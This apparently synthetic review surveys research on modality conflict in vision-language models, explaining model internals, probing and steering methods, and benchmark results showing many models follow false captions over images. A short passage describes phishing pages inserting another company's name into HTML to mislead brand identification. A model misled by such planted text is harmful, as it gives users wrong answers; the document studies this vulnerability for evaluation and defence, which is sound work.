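# Modality preference and steering failure in vision-language models

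## How images and text reach a vision-language model's answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about documents, and they often supply text about an image along with the image itself. The two sometimes conflict. For example, a user might upload a photo of a red mug with the caption "This mug is blue" and ask, "What colour is the mug?"

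Researchers call the form in which information arrives a modality, here image or text. The mug is a case of modality conflict, in which the image and the text support different answers to the same question. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for conflict by asking the model the question with the image alone, then with the text alone. The two modalities conflict if the most probable answers differ. A model has a modality preference if its answers tend to follow the same modality over many such cases. Steering means trying to change that preference by editing the model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. The target modality is the one the model should follow, according to the user or the task. In the mug example, the target depends on what the user needs. Someone checking a shop's captions for mistakes wants "red", while someone asking what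 colour the seller advertised wants "blue".

The choice between image and text can matter a great deal in medicine. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical systems that automatically retrieve a patient's earlier records to accompany the current chest X-ray. Those records may be out of date or concern another part of the body. If an old report describes clear lungs and today's scan shows fluid, a model that follows the report misses the fluid. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) lists retrieved passages, captions, metadata and users' own descriptions as text that can contradict an image. For example, a photo may show a new name over a shop door while a retrieved directory entry gives the old one. Models often favour the text in such conflicts, and in both examples the text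 is wrong. Deleting the less trusted input would remove the conflict, but as Pan and colleagues point out, it would also discard useful information in the more common case where image and text agree.

### From pixels to a word

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same three parts in the technical reports of all the models it evaluated.

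The photo of the mug starts as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The encoder cuts the grid into square patches. In Vo's example, each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, which gives a list of 768 numbers that the encoder multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector. A transformer, the kind of neural network also used in current language models, then updates each patch's vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of red glaze can reflect that the glaze belongs to a mug. Systems often split large photos into tiles before encoding them. According to *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025), a tile of 448 by 448 pixels typically ends up as 256 vectors. That is consistent with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which would give 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 vectors, and then 256 after each two-by-two block is merged into one.

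The language model can't use the encoder's vectors directly, so a small network, called the projector or connector, maps each of them into the language model's vector space. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes this as a mapping into the semantic space of text. The language model's tokenizer splits the caption and the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. The system then joins everything into one sequence of about 256 image tokens and a handful each of caption and question tokens. Vo also describes a different design, in which the image vectors stay outside the sequence and extra attention layers let the text tokens draw on them.

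From here on, the language model processes image tokens and text tokens in the same way. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each token is represented at each layer by a vector called its hidden state. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its output to the token's hidden state. Most of the models with seven or eight billion parameters in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), by Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, have between 28 and 32 layers, and the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, has 80.

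An attention head moves information from some tokens to others. For the token at position *i*, the head computes a score for each source token *j*, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum. In the notation of Pan and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(a_{ij})\, v_j$$

The head computes the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ from the hidden states with learned matrices. The query and key vectors have length $d$. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The mask $M_{ij}$ is zero for tokens up to position *i* and minus infinity for later ones, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

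Because the weights sum to one, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose that, for a head at the last token of the question, each of the 40 image tokens covering the mug has a score of 0 and the caption's word "blue" has a score of 2. Then "blue" gets about 7.4 times the weight of each of those image tokens, but together they get about 5.4 times the weight of "blue". A token's influence depends on the content of its value vector as well as its weight.

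The mask also makes the order of the inputs matter. If the photo comes before the caption, the hidden states of the image tokens contain no information from the caption at any layer, so the model can combine the two sources only at the caption, question or answer tokens. If the caption comes first, the image tokens can attend to the word "blue", and their hidden states can include information from both sources.

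The MLP is a small network that transforms each token's hidden state separately. It doesn't move information between tokens, so the red in the photo can influence the answer only if attention heads carry information about the color from the image tokens to the position where the model produces the answer.

That position is the last token in the sequence. After the final layer, the model multiplies this token's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each entry, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Pan and colleagues measure the state of a conflict by the difference

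$$\Delta = \log p(\text{red}) - \log p(\text{blue})$$

Both probabilities share the same softmax denominator, so the difference between their logs equals the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". When this margin is 1, "red" is about 2.7 times as probable as "blue", and when it is negative, "blue" is more probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process, so in an answer such as "The mug is red" it chooses between the conflicting colors at the fourth word.

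No part of this design is built specifically to compare the photo with the caption or to rank them by reliability. How a model responds when the two disagree comes from its training.

### Three conflicts that are easy to confuse

In the example of the mug with the wrong caption, the image and the supplied text each support a different answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues designed MC², a set of 2,000 conflicts of this kind. They used weaker VLMs to screen candidate cases and kept those in which the models could understand the image and the text separately, so that a failure to read one of the two would not be mistaken for a preference. They also tried to keep the models' own knowledge from influencing the answers by choosing questions that the supplied image or text answers directly.

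Even without a caption, a question can contain a false premise that the image contradicts, such as "What colour is the saucer?" when the photo shows a mug and no saucer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, use a photo of a surfing dog and a question about the colour of a ball that is not in it. They distinguish false premises about objects (a cat where the image has only a dog), attributes (a red apple that is green in the image) and relationships (a cat on the table that is really on the floor). Their paper calls all of these "modality conflict", which can be confusing because the question about the ball proposes no colour, so there is no text-supported answer to compare with an image-supported one. The right response is to point out that the ball is missing, and the researchers score whether the model does so or invents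 a colour. The distinction between false premises and conflicting captions is not perfectly sharp, since a question such as "Who left the blue mug on the table?" can include the caption's claim.

An image can conflict with a model's prior even without misleading text. The prior is what the model expects from training, independent of the image and text it is given. Researchers study this conflict using things that have a usual colour, unlike mugs, which come in every colour. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of realistic altered images that includes a blue strawberry. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use the dataset's blue banana to ask why a VLM might answer "yellow". Whether that answer is wrong depends on how the question is worded. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs the same recoloured object with two questions,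 one asking what colour it is "here" and the other what colour it "usually" is. For the second question, the prior gives the correct answer and the image is a distraction.

Real inputs can combine these conflicts. If a model is given a photo of a blue banana with the caption "A yellow banana" and answers "yellow", the answer could have come from the caption or from the prior. Lai and Huang address this by keeping the image and question fixed and changing only the text, which is true, false, irrelevant or absent. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) sets text against prior, even though its inputs include images. The image only identifies a celebrity, and a supplied sentence gives a false fact about that person, such as a wrong birth year.

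Results from one kind of conflict may not hold for another, because conflicts differ in where the information comes from and what response they require. In the captioned mug photo, the word "blue" is in the caption's tokens, so shifting attention from the caption to the photo might change the answer. The blue banana has no caption to shift attention away from, because "yellow" comes from the model's learned weights. When a question wrongly assumes that the mug has a saucer, a model that relies more on the photo must still respond differently, by saying that there is no saucer. *KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports separate scores for how often a model gives the original colour of a recoloured object and how often it acknowledges that it cannot answer when the object has been removed. It also includes a category in which the conflict is between two images rather than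 between an image and text.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

When an object is red in a photo but blue in the caption, a model may answer "blue" either because the photo's color information never reached the language model or because it did and the caption overrode it. The answer alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers examine the model's internals, using methods that differ in how much they can prove.

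A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) traces the approach to Alain and Bengio (2016). For example, researchers could collect a layer's hidden states for a thousand photos of red and blue mugs, train a probe to tell the colours apart, and test it on new photos. If the probe succeeds, the colour is recoverable from that layer. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions that a probe may extract information in a way unrelated to the model's own computation, and that later layers may never use that information. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats probes as detectors of correlations rather than of causal variables.

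The logit lens requires no trained classifier. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's own last steps to it, which *MicroLens* (2026) specifies as the final normalisation (a rescaling of the vector) and the unembedding. This produces a set of logits for that layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the lens as showing which answer the model would prefer if decoding stopped there. For the mug, plotting the logits of "red" and "blue" at each layer would show where one overtakes the other. The lens also shows only correlation, and it can mislead in early layers because the model doesn't normally turn their hidden states directly into words.

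To find out what causes an answer, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, they save an internal activation from one run, insert it into another run in place of the original, and check whether the answer changes. In the mug example, they could run the photo without the caption, save the output of a single attention head, and insert it while the model processes the photo and caption together. If the margin moves towards "red", the replacement caused the move, since the input stayed the same. Researchers must also choose which token positions to patch. If patching the last token changes nothing, patching the image tokens may still have an effect.

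Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers switch a component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see what goes wrong. If the model stops answering "blue" when a certain head is off, that head contributed to the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses ablation to check probes, by removing the features a probe relies on and testing whether the model's output changes. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the missing one.

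Researchers add a steering vector to a model's hidden states at run time to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They often build the vector from a contrast, such as the average hidden state in runs where the model followed the image minus the average in runs where it followed the text. Because adding the vector is an intervention, if the answer changes from "blue" to "red", the vector caused the change. However, the model may not rely on that direction without the intervention. The addition also affects every later computation that uses those hidden states, so researchers need to check that the rest of the output still makes sense before treating a switch to "red" as successful steering.

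## Which input models follow in controlled conflicts

Researchers measure a VLM's modality preference by counting how many of its answers match the image and how many match the text. They also have to rule out other explanations, such as the model misreading the image or a tendency to pick the first option listed.

### How MC² isolates a preference

Zhang and colleagues built the conflicts in MC² from an existing dataset of everyday photos with questions and answers. They used two language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, to write a rival answer to each question and a passage of about 40 words supporting it. In one item, the photo shows a birthday cake shaped like a fire truck, while the passage describes a cake shaped like a police car. The 2,000 items cover eight tasks, 250 each: naming a sport, an object, an activity or a colour, counting, judging someone's mood, answering questions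 about positions, and identifying other attributes such as shape. In the counting items, the rival answer is off by only one or two, so a photo of five people comes with a passage that describes four.

Three annotators checked that the photo alone and the passage alone each lead to the intended answer, and that the two answers differ. They fixed or threw out items that failed. At least one odd item remained, which asks what the cows in the background are doing. The cows in the photo are running, but the passage is about three sheep eating grass. A model that answers "running" may do so because the passage never mentions cows.

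The researchers also tested the models with one input at a time. All 17 models they list averaged over 95% correct from the photo alone and from the passage alone. Some tasks were harder. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, counted correctly from the photo alone 84.4% of the time. But when the passage gave a different number, it followed the photo in 2.4% of counting items, so misreading the photo can't explain most of its text-supported answers.

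Each question offers two options, one from the photo and one from the passage. The model answers it twice, with the options in swapped order, and the researchers keep the answer only if it is the same both times. This removes the habit of always picking option A. They then calculate the Vision Ratio:

$$\text{Vision Ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}} + S_{\text{text}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{vision}}$ is the share of items where the model gave the image-supported answer, and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the share where it gave the text-supported one. If a model follows the image in 30 of 100 conflicts, follows the text in 50, and gives no usable answer in the other 20, its Vision Ratio is 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%. A ratio above 50% means the model leans towards the image.

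MC² has no target modality, so a low Vision Ratio reflects a model's preference, not its mistakes. The paper also reports that the ratio "aligns with human preference". For this comparison, the researchers had four models explain their answers to 100 items, and three annotators labelled which input each explanation relied on. The ratios from their labels were within about 2.7 points of the automatic ones on average. The annotators were not asked which source they would have trusted themselves, so the result doesn't show that models and people prefer the same source.

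### Most models lean towards text, and some don't

Of the 21 models in MC², 14 lean towards text. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave the image-supported answer in 11.9% of items and the text-supported answer in 77.2%, for a Vision Ratio of 13.4%. The seven that lean towards the image are GPT-4o-mini, all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and the three larger sizes of InternVL3. All 21 models came out between 2023 and the first half of 2025, so they are now roughly one and a half to three years old.

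| Model family | Vision Ratio by size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B: 13.4%, 13B: 15.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7B: 8.5%, 13B: 9.7%, 34B: 25.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7B: 26.3%, 72B: 30.1% |
| InternVL3 | 9B: 41.2%, 14B: 55.0%, 38B: 62.4%, 78B: 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: 59.6%, 32B: 67.9%, 72B: 78.6% |

Within every family, larger models lean more towards the image, but the size of this effect varies a lot. InternVL3's Vision Ratio rises by 40 points between its smallest and largest versions, while LLaVA-OneVision's rises by about four with a tenfold increase in size. A model's family often matters more than its size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has twice the Vision Ratio of LLaVA-OneVision-72B and a far higher one than its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, which has the same number of parameters and a Vision Ratio of 16.3%.

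The averages also combine very different results on different tasks. GPT-4o-mini has an overall Vision Ratio of about 61%, but its ratio is 97% for sports and 25% for counting. On a benchmark with only counting questions, it would appear to lean towards text. LLaVA-OneVision-7B leans towards text overall, but towards the image when asked what an object is. Almost every model leans towards the text on questions about mood. That may be sensible, since a girl described as bored in the text could still be smiling in the photo.

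### Vision Ratio and visual ability

Zhang and colleagues compared the Vision Ratios of ten models with their average scores on seven standard tests of visual understanding, such as reading charts and answering questions about real-world photos. The rank correlation was 0.964, where 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order. Including three more models from the paper's table lowers the correlation to about 0.93.

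This correlation doesn't prove that a stronger lean towards images makes a model better at visual tasks. The ten models come from only four families, and within a family the larger models score higher on both measures. More capable vision encoders, better training data or size could raise both without either causing the other. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the models are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-9B have the same average score on the visual tests, 75.5, but one leans towards the image and the other towards the text. Qwen2-VL-7B scores only 2.6 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its Vision Ratio is 43 points lower. So a model can understand images well and still follow the text when the two conflict.

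### How much accuracy wrong text costs

In many applications, the model should rely on the image and treat the text only as a hint. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when the hint is wrong. They used 5,500 questions from four tasks: everyday photos, scanned documents, maths problems with figures, and identifying a website's brand from a screenshot. They asked each question with three kinds of added text: matching, corrupted and irrelevant. For example, one question asks which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the answer is pepper. The matching text says that the pizza has green pepper slices, the corrupted text says broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text is an encyclopedia passage about the schooling of a man from Kentucky. A sentence before the added text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

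On everyday photos, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy was 79% both with no added text and with irrelevant text. Matching text raised it to 92%, and corrupted text lowered it to 29%. The model therefore used text that seemed to answer the question, whether or not the text was true.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the ten models, first without added text and then with corrupted text. All ten date from around 2024.

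| Model | Everyday photos | Documents | Maths | Website brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 56.3 → 49.3 | 90.2 → 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 58.9 → 41.2 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 55.4 → 28.9 | 89.7 → 86.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 → 49.3 | 74.0 → 38.4 | 44.9 → 32.9 | 87.4 → 41.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 53.6 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 19.7 | 78.6 → 55.3 |

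Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet, which lost almost no accuracy outside the maths problems. The open models generally lost more than the proprietary ones, although Claude Haiku, a smaller proprietary model than Sonnet, fell from 50% to 26% on everyday photos. The brand task is the closest to a real attack, because its text is the page's HTML, where a phishing site can insert another company's name. Molmo-7B-D lost more than half its accuracy on this task, while GPT-4o lost none.

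The paper also reports the share of text answers among all text and image answers, a measure close to the Vision Ratio that it calls the Text Preference Ratio. For LLaVA-NeXT with corrupted text on everyday photos, this ratio fell from 85.5% in the 7B model to 67.6% in the 34B model. In MC², the equivalent text share for the same two models fell from 91.5% to 74.8%. The two tests used different questions and scoring, but in both of them LLaVA-NeXT leaned heavily towards text, and the larger model did so less.

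### Harder problems can move models towards the image

In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) studied how the preference changes with difficulty. They built five datasets. Three cover mathematical tasks: deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected, deciding whether a function is convex, and finding the roots of a polynomial. The fourth contains physics and chemistry questions, and the fifth contains descriptions of where things are in photos. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 90B and two sizes of Qwen2-VL, all from 2024. To avoid mistaking inability for preference, they counted only problems that the model solved when the image and text agreed.

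In the polynomial dataset, the image is a plot and the text is a formula. Suppose the plot shows x² − x − 6, which crosses the horizontal axis at 3 and −2. The researchers change one root, say from 3 to 5, which makes the formula x² − 3x − 10. A model that answers "3 and −2" has followed the plot, and one that answers "5 and −2" has followed the formula. Models mostly followed the formula on polynomials of degree one, but increasingly followed the plot from degree two upwards. The graph problems, which pair a drawing with a table of which nodes are connected, showed a similar change. Models tended to follow the table when there were few connections, but most relied entirely on the drawing when there were 32 or more.

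Models may follow whichever input is easier to use. Solving a linear equation takes one step, while solving a cubic takes a lot of algebra, though its roots are still visible on the plot. When the researchers asked which input would be easier for each problem, the stronger models usually named the one they had followed. When the weaker models named the wrong one, their explanations mostly referred to the type of task and ignored the particular problem. Raising the degree makes the algebra harder, but it also increases the number of roots on which the plot and the formula agree, because the researchers change only one root at any degree. At degree four, the two inputs still agree on three of the four roots.

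The same explanation would fit the counting results in MC², where the model has to count objects in the photo but can more or less read the number in the passage. It fits the mood questions less well, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B identified the mood correctly from 97.2% of the photos when shown them without the passage, but followed the photo in only 2.8% of the conflicts.

The move towards images was also far from universal. All five models leaned towards text on convexity overall, and the Qwen models showed no steady trend as the formulas got longer. On hard science questions, models often failed even when the image and text agreed, which leaves fewer cases for judging preference. GPT-4o's preference on photos depended on the spatial relation in the question. It tended to follow the text for "facing" and "parallel to", and the image for "above" and "beside". For each model and task, Pezeshkpour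 and colleagues subtract the percentage of text-supported answers from the percentage of image-supported ones. In the published version, the results range from +56.8 to −85.1, so a single figure for how much "VLMs" favour text would be meaningless.

### Models that also hear

Much of the early work reported that text dominates. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for omni-modal models, which take audio as well as images and text. The test used 1,000 conflicts in which a sentence, a picture and a sound each come from a different category, such as animals, vehicles or musical instruments. The model chooses which of three labels best describes what the example is mainly about. A model with no preference would pick each modality a third of the time.

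Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in any of the tests described here, chose the picture in 72% and the text in 7%. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text 52% of the time. Most models chose the sound in 10% of cases or fewer. When the researchers removed the sound and left only a sentence and a picture, all ten models favoured the picture. A model's preference between text and pictures can therefore depend on whether a sound is also present, even if the model mostly ignores the sound.

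The results are good evidence against the claim that models always follow the text, but weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that omni-modal design moved models towards images, because Qwen2.5-VL takes no audio and already leans towards the image in MC². The text in this test is also unusually weak. The sentence only restates a label, as in "the bird is squawking", whereas an MC² passage describes a whole scene in detail. And the three inputs don't really contradict each other, because a bird can squawk while a car drives past. A model asked what such an example is "mainly about" might reasonably pick the picture without treating the text as unreliable.

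### What forced choices and discarded answers leave out

A person shown the fire-truck cake and the passage about a police car would probably mention that the two don't match. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider this the ideal response, and a few of their models did report both roots for the simplest polynomials. MC² and the omni-modal test only let the model choose one of the options, so their scores can't distinguish a model that would silently follow the text in an ordinary conversation from one that would point out the conflict. A forced choice also records a near-tie and an overwhelming preference as the same answer.

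Discarding inconsistent answers gives more weight in the Vision Ratio to conflicts in which the model has a strong preference. When the preference is weak, the model's tendency to choose the first option may decide the answer. Swapping the options then produces an inconsistent pair, and MC² drops the item. It drops about 11% of items for LLaVA-1.5-7B and about 20% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rising to 32% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on colour questions.

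Assigning all the dropped items to one side shows how much they could matter. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave 20.9% image answers and 58.6% text answers. Even if every dropped item counted as an image answer, the image total would reach only 41.4%, so the model would still lean towards text. The same worst-case calculation leaves the direction unchanged for 19 of the 21 models. The exceptions, InternVL3-9B and InternVL3-14B, are already close to an even split. The dropped items could therefore change the exact ratios, but not the general finding that most of these models lean towards text.

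Dropped answers seem to matter more in *Words or Vision*, where the models write their own answers. An answer counts towards the Text Preference Ratio only if it exactly matches the one the model gave with the image alone or the text alone. On everyday photos with corrupted text, Qwen2-VL-7B has a ratio of only 29%, compared with a text share of 84% in MC². Yet its accuracy in *Words or Vision* fell by 35 points, more than that of Molmo-7B-D, whose ratio is 59%. This suggests that the corrupted text often led Qwen2-VL-7B to answers that matched neither of its earlier ones and so were left out of the ratio. The accuracy loss is therefore more informative than the ratio here.

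Even the direction of a preference can depend on the test. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models an image with a mismatched caption and told them which of the two to report. They compared each model's accuracy with a baseline in which it received only the input it had to report. LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when told to report the caption than when told to report the image, which they interpret as a bias towards the image. In MC², the LLaVA-OneVision model of the same size leans clearly towards text. MC² measures which input a model follows without guidance, while Hua, Yun and Pavlick's test measures how well it can ignore an input when told to. The inputs also differ, and even the order of the image and text can change the answer.

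## What changes the preference from one input to the next

A Vision Ratio is an average over many conflicts, so it can't explain why a model follows the photo in one case and the caption in the next. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes that relative uncertainty and an inherent preference together decide each case. Relative uncertainty compares how unsure the model is when it has only the text with how unsure it is when it has only the image. The inherent preference, which the researchers describe as stable, shows when the model is about equally unsure of both. On this account, a model may follow a caption because it is easier to interpret than the photo, even if the model has no general preference for text.

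### Measuring how unsure a model is

The researchers measure uncertainty by entropy. They ask the question with the image alone and again with the text alone, and for each they calculate

$$H = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to answer *y*. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one answer, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the photo of the mug alone gives "red" 98% and "blue" 2%. The entropy is about 0.10. If a roundabout caption alone gives "blue" 60% and "red" 40%, the entropy is about 0.67, so the text leaves the model less sure than the photo does. Entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is right. A model that confidently mistakes red for brown has low entropy too.

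To vary uncertainty, the researchers drew 400 sets of coloured shapes, each with 14 images and three conflicting descriptions. In the easiest image, the shape in question is alone on a white canvas. In the hardest, it takes up about 5% of the image and appears with 70 other shapes, most of which overlap it. The simplest description says, for example, that the triangle is blue. The next says that the triangle is the same colour as a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue. The last compares the triangle to a familiar object of that colour without naming the colour. Because the researchers assigned the colours at random, a model can't get the answer from its prior.

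*Beyond Fixed Biases* reports that in every model tested, the share of text-supported answers fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. It reports the same trend for the shapes and materials of 3D objects, for the colour, object, attribute and position questions in MC², and with other measures of uncertainty.

Somewhere along this curve, the model follows the image and the text equally often. The researchers call this the balance point and use it to measure inherent preference. If, at this point, the model is much less sure of its answer from the text than from the image, it leans towards text. A low Vision Ratio alone can't show this, because it could also mean that the model reads photos poorly.

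Despite the name "inherent preference", the researchers report that the balance point varies significantly between datasets, which they interpret as a preference for particular types of data. If every dataset can have its own balance point, the account is compatible with almost any overall preference for one input over the other. Its testable prediction is that, within a dataset, making one input harder moves answers towards the other.

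### Wavering between the two answers

The same researchers used the logit lens to see which answer led at each layer. They counted an oscillation each time the lead switched between the image-supported answer and the text-supported one, ignoring unrelated tokens that led in between. LLaVA-1.6-7B (also called LLaVA-NeXT-7B) averaged 1.43 oscillations in cases close to its balance point and 0.71 in the rest. Oscillations were rarer when the text described a different shape and so didn't conflict with the image, averaging 0.35 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

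One example paired the same image with easy, medium and hard text descriptions. With the easy description, the text-supported answer quickly gained the higher logit and kept it. With the hard one, the image-supported answer ended with the higher logit. With the medium one, the difference between the two logits oscillated around zero through many layers. *Beyond Fixed Biases* reports that these oscillations occur in the middle to late layers, and that fine-tuning on cases near the balance point generalises better than fine-tuning on cases that strongly favour one modality.

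The researchers see the oscillations as the cause of the model's hesitation. But when two logits are nearly equal, any small update can swap their order, so we would expect oscillations in any near-tie, whatever caused it. The researchers also didn't test whether suppressing the oscillations would make the answers more consistent.

### What blurring the photo does

Pan and colleagues changed the strength of the image directly by applying three levels of Gaussian blur to photos from MC². They tested Qwen3-VL-8B with the photo alone, then with the photo and a conflicting text. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

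| Photo | Photo alone: image-supported | Conflict: image-supported | Conflict: text-supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.40 | 47.25 | 42.20 |
| Blur 1 | 84.10 | 40.00 | 49.25 |
| Blur 2 | 77.35 | 14.10 | 73.95 |
| Blur 3 | 65.10 | 3.20 | 84.65 |

At the strongest blur, the model still answered correctly from the photo alone in 65.10% of cases, but it followed the photo in only 3.20% of conflicts. So in at least 61.9% of cases, it could answer from the blurred photo but didn't give that answer when the text contradicted it. Almost all the answers that stopped following the photo followed the text instead, which brought the text's share close to the model's 87.85% accuracy with the text alone.

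The second fall is so much steeper because, in a conflict, the evidence from the photo also has to outweigh the caption. Without a caption, it only needs to make "red" more probable than any other answer. Suppose the sharp photo gives "red" a margin of 4 over "blue", using the difference in log probabilities introduced earlier, and a caption that says "blue" shifts the margin by 3 towards "blue". With both inputs, the margin is 1 and the model answers "red". If blur halves the photo's contribution to 2, the photo alone still gives "red" a probability of 88% when those are the only two answers. With the caption, the margin is −1 and the model answers "blue". Real models don't simply add up evidence like this, but the example shows how the caption can determine the answer while the photo is still readable.

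The effect of blurring also depends on the model's initial preference. Qwen3-VL-8B split almost evenly between the sharp photos and the text, so many of its conflicts were probably close enough for a small loss of image evidence to tip them. A model like LLaVA-1.5-7B already rarely follows the photo in MC², so that rate has much less room to fall. Pan and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't calculate relative uncertainty, so their result is consistent with the uncertainty account but doesn't test its curve. Relying more on text when a photo is blurry isn't obviously a fault, but it is worrying how completely the model abandons photos it can still mostly read.

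### False text can be more or less persuasive

Changing the text can matter just as much. Lai and Huang used 499 images that defy common sense and paired each with a false sentence supporting the common-sense answer. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% with the images alone and 7.9% with false text written by Gemini 3 Flash, even with an instruction to prioritize the image. But when GPT-4o rewrote the false text for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on them. How robust GPT-5.1 appears can therefore depend heavily on which model writes the false text. The choice of those 100 images could explain some of the 60-point difference, but probably not all of it.

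Lai and Huang also had Gemini write weaker versions of the false text. On the unusual images, these versions raised GPT-5.1's accuracy above its score with no text at all. Lai and Huang suggest that a vague sentence may point the model to the right subject without committing it to an answer. The result doesn't fit neatly with the view that image and text simply compete, since false text should then only lower accuracy. The original sentences were more specific, less hedged and more assertive about the image, so the experiment can't show which of these differences made them so damaging.

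GPT-5.1 was also the only one of the six models that did not score higher with the false text than with the image alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. The instruction to prioritise the image appeared only when there was text, so it may have caused some of the improvement.

*When Helpful Text Hurts* (Le, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) compared several kinds of unhelpful text while keeping the image, question and answer options fixed. Some texts were irrelevant, some described a part of the image that the question wasn't about, and some contradicted the image without favouring any option. The most harmful kind contradicted the image and described one particular wrong option without using that option's words. For the mug, an example would be "the glaze is the shade of a clear sky". This kind of text lowered accuracy by up to 53.1%. Le and colleagues matched its length to that of the truthful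 text, so length is unlikely to explain the effect.

The uncertainty account would predict this, because the model is less certain which other answer to choose when a text only contradicts the photo than when it points clearly to "blue". The preference for text that a benchmark measures can therefore depend on how specifically its false passages support a rival answer.

### The same passage as text and as an image

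In all these experiments, the image and the text contain different kinds of information. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) removed that difference by rendering a text passage as an image, in black letters on a white background. They tested whether 13 models use a passage differently when it is shown as an image, with questions from the ConflictQA and NQ-SWAP datasets. They call treating both forms alike "modality robustness".

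To check its prior, each model first answered every question five times without a passage, and only questions on which it gave the same answer each time were kept. The model then received a passage supporting a different answer. This passage is false whenever the model's memory is correct, so a model that follows the passage more often isn't necessarily doing better. Because models remember different things, each had its own set of questions. On ConflictQA, the number of questions ranged from 589 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B to 4,049 for GPT-4o.

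Lee and colleagues count a model as following a passage only if it gives the passage's answer in three runs out of three. If $F_{\text{image}}$ and $F_{\text{text}}$ are the shares of questions on which it follows the image and the text, the image-over-text gap is

$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{image}} - F_{\text{text}}}{F_{\text{image}} + F_{\text{text}}}$$

The gap runs from −100, when the model only ever follows text, to +100, when it only ever follows images.

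In the first test, the model received one passage, either as text or as an image. On each dataset, nine of the 13 models followed it more often as an image, though seven of those nine gaps were below 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gaps, at +42.86 on ConflictQA and +22.63 on NQ-SWAP, while GPT-5.4 had gaps of +15.29 and +3.80. The published figures imply that Claude followed the ConflictQA passages about 53% of the time as images and about 21% as text. Both LLaVA models followed text more often. The gap compares how well each form overrides the model's prior. It isn't a modality preference in the usual sense, because the model never sees an image and a text that disagree.

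Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B could all read the images, transcribing the passages almost perfectly. Global changes to text colour or background made little difference, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

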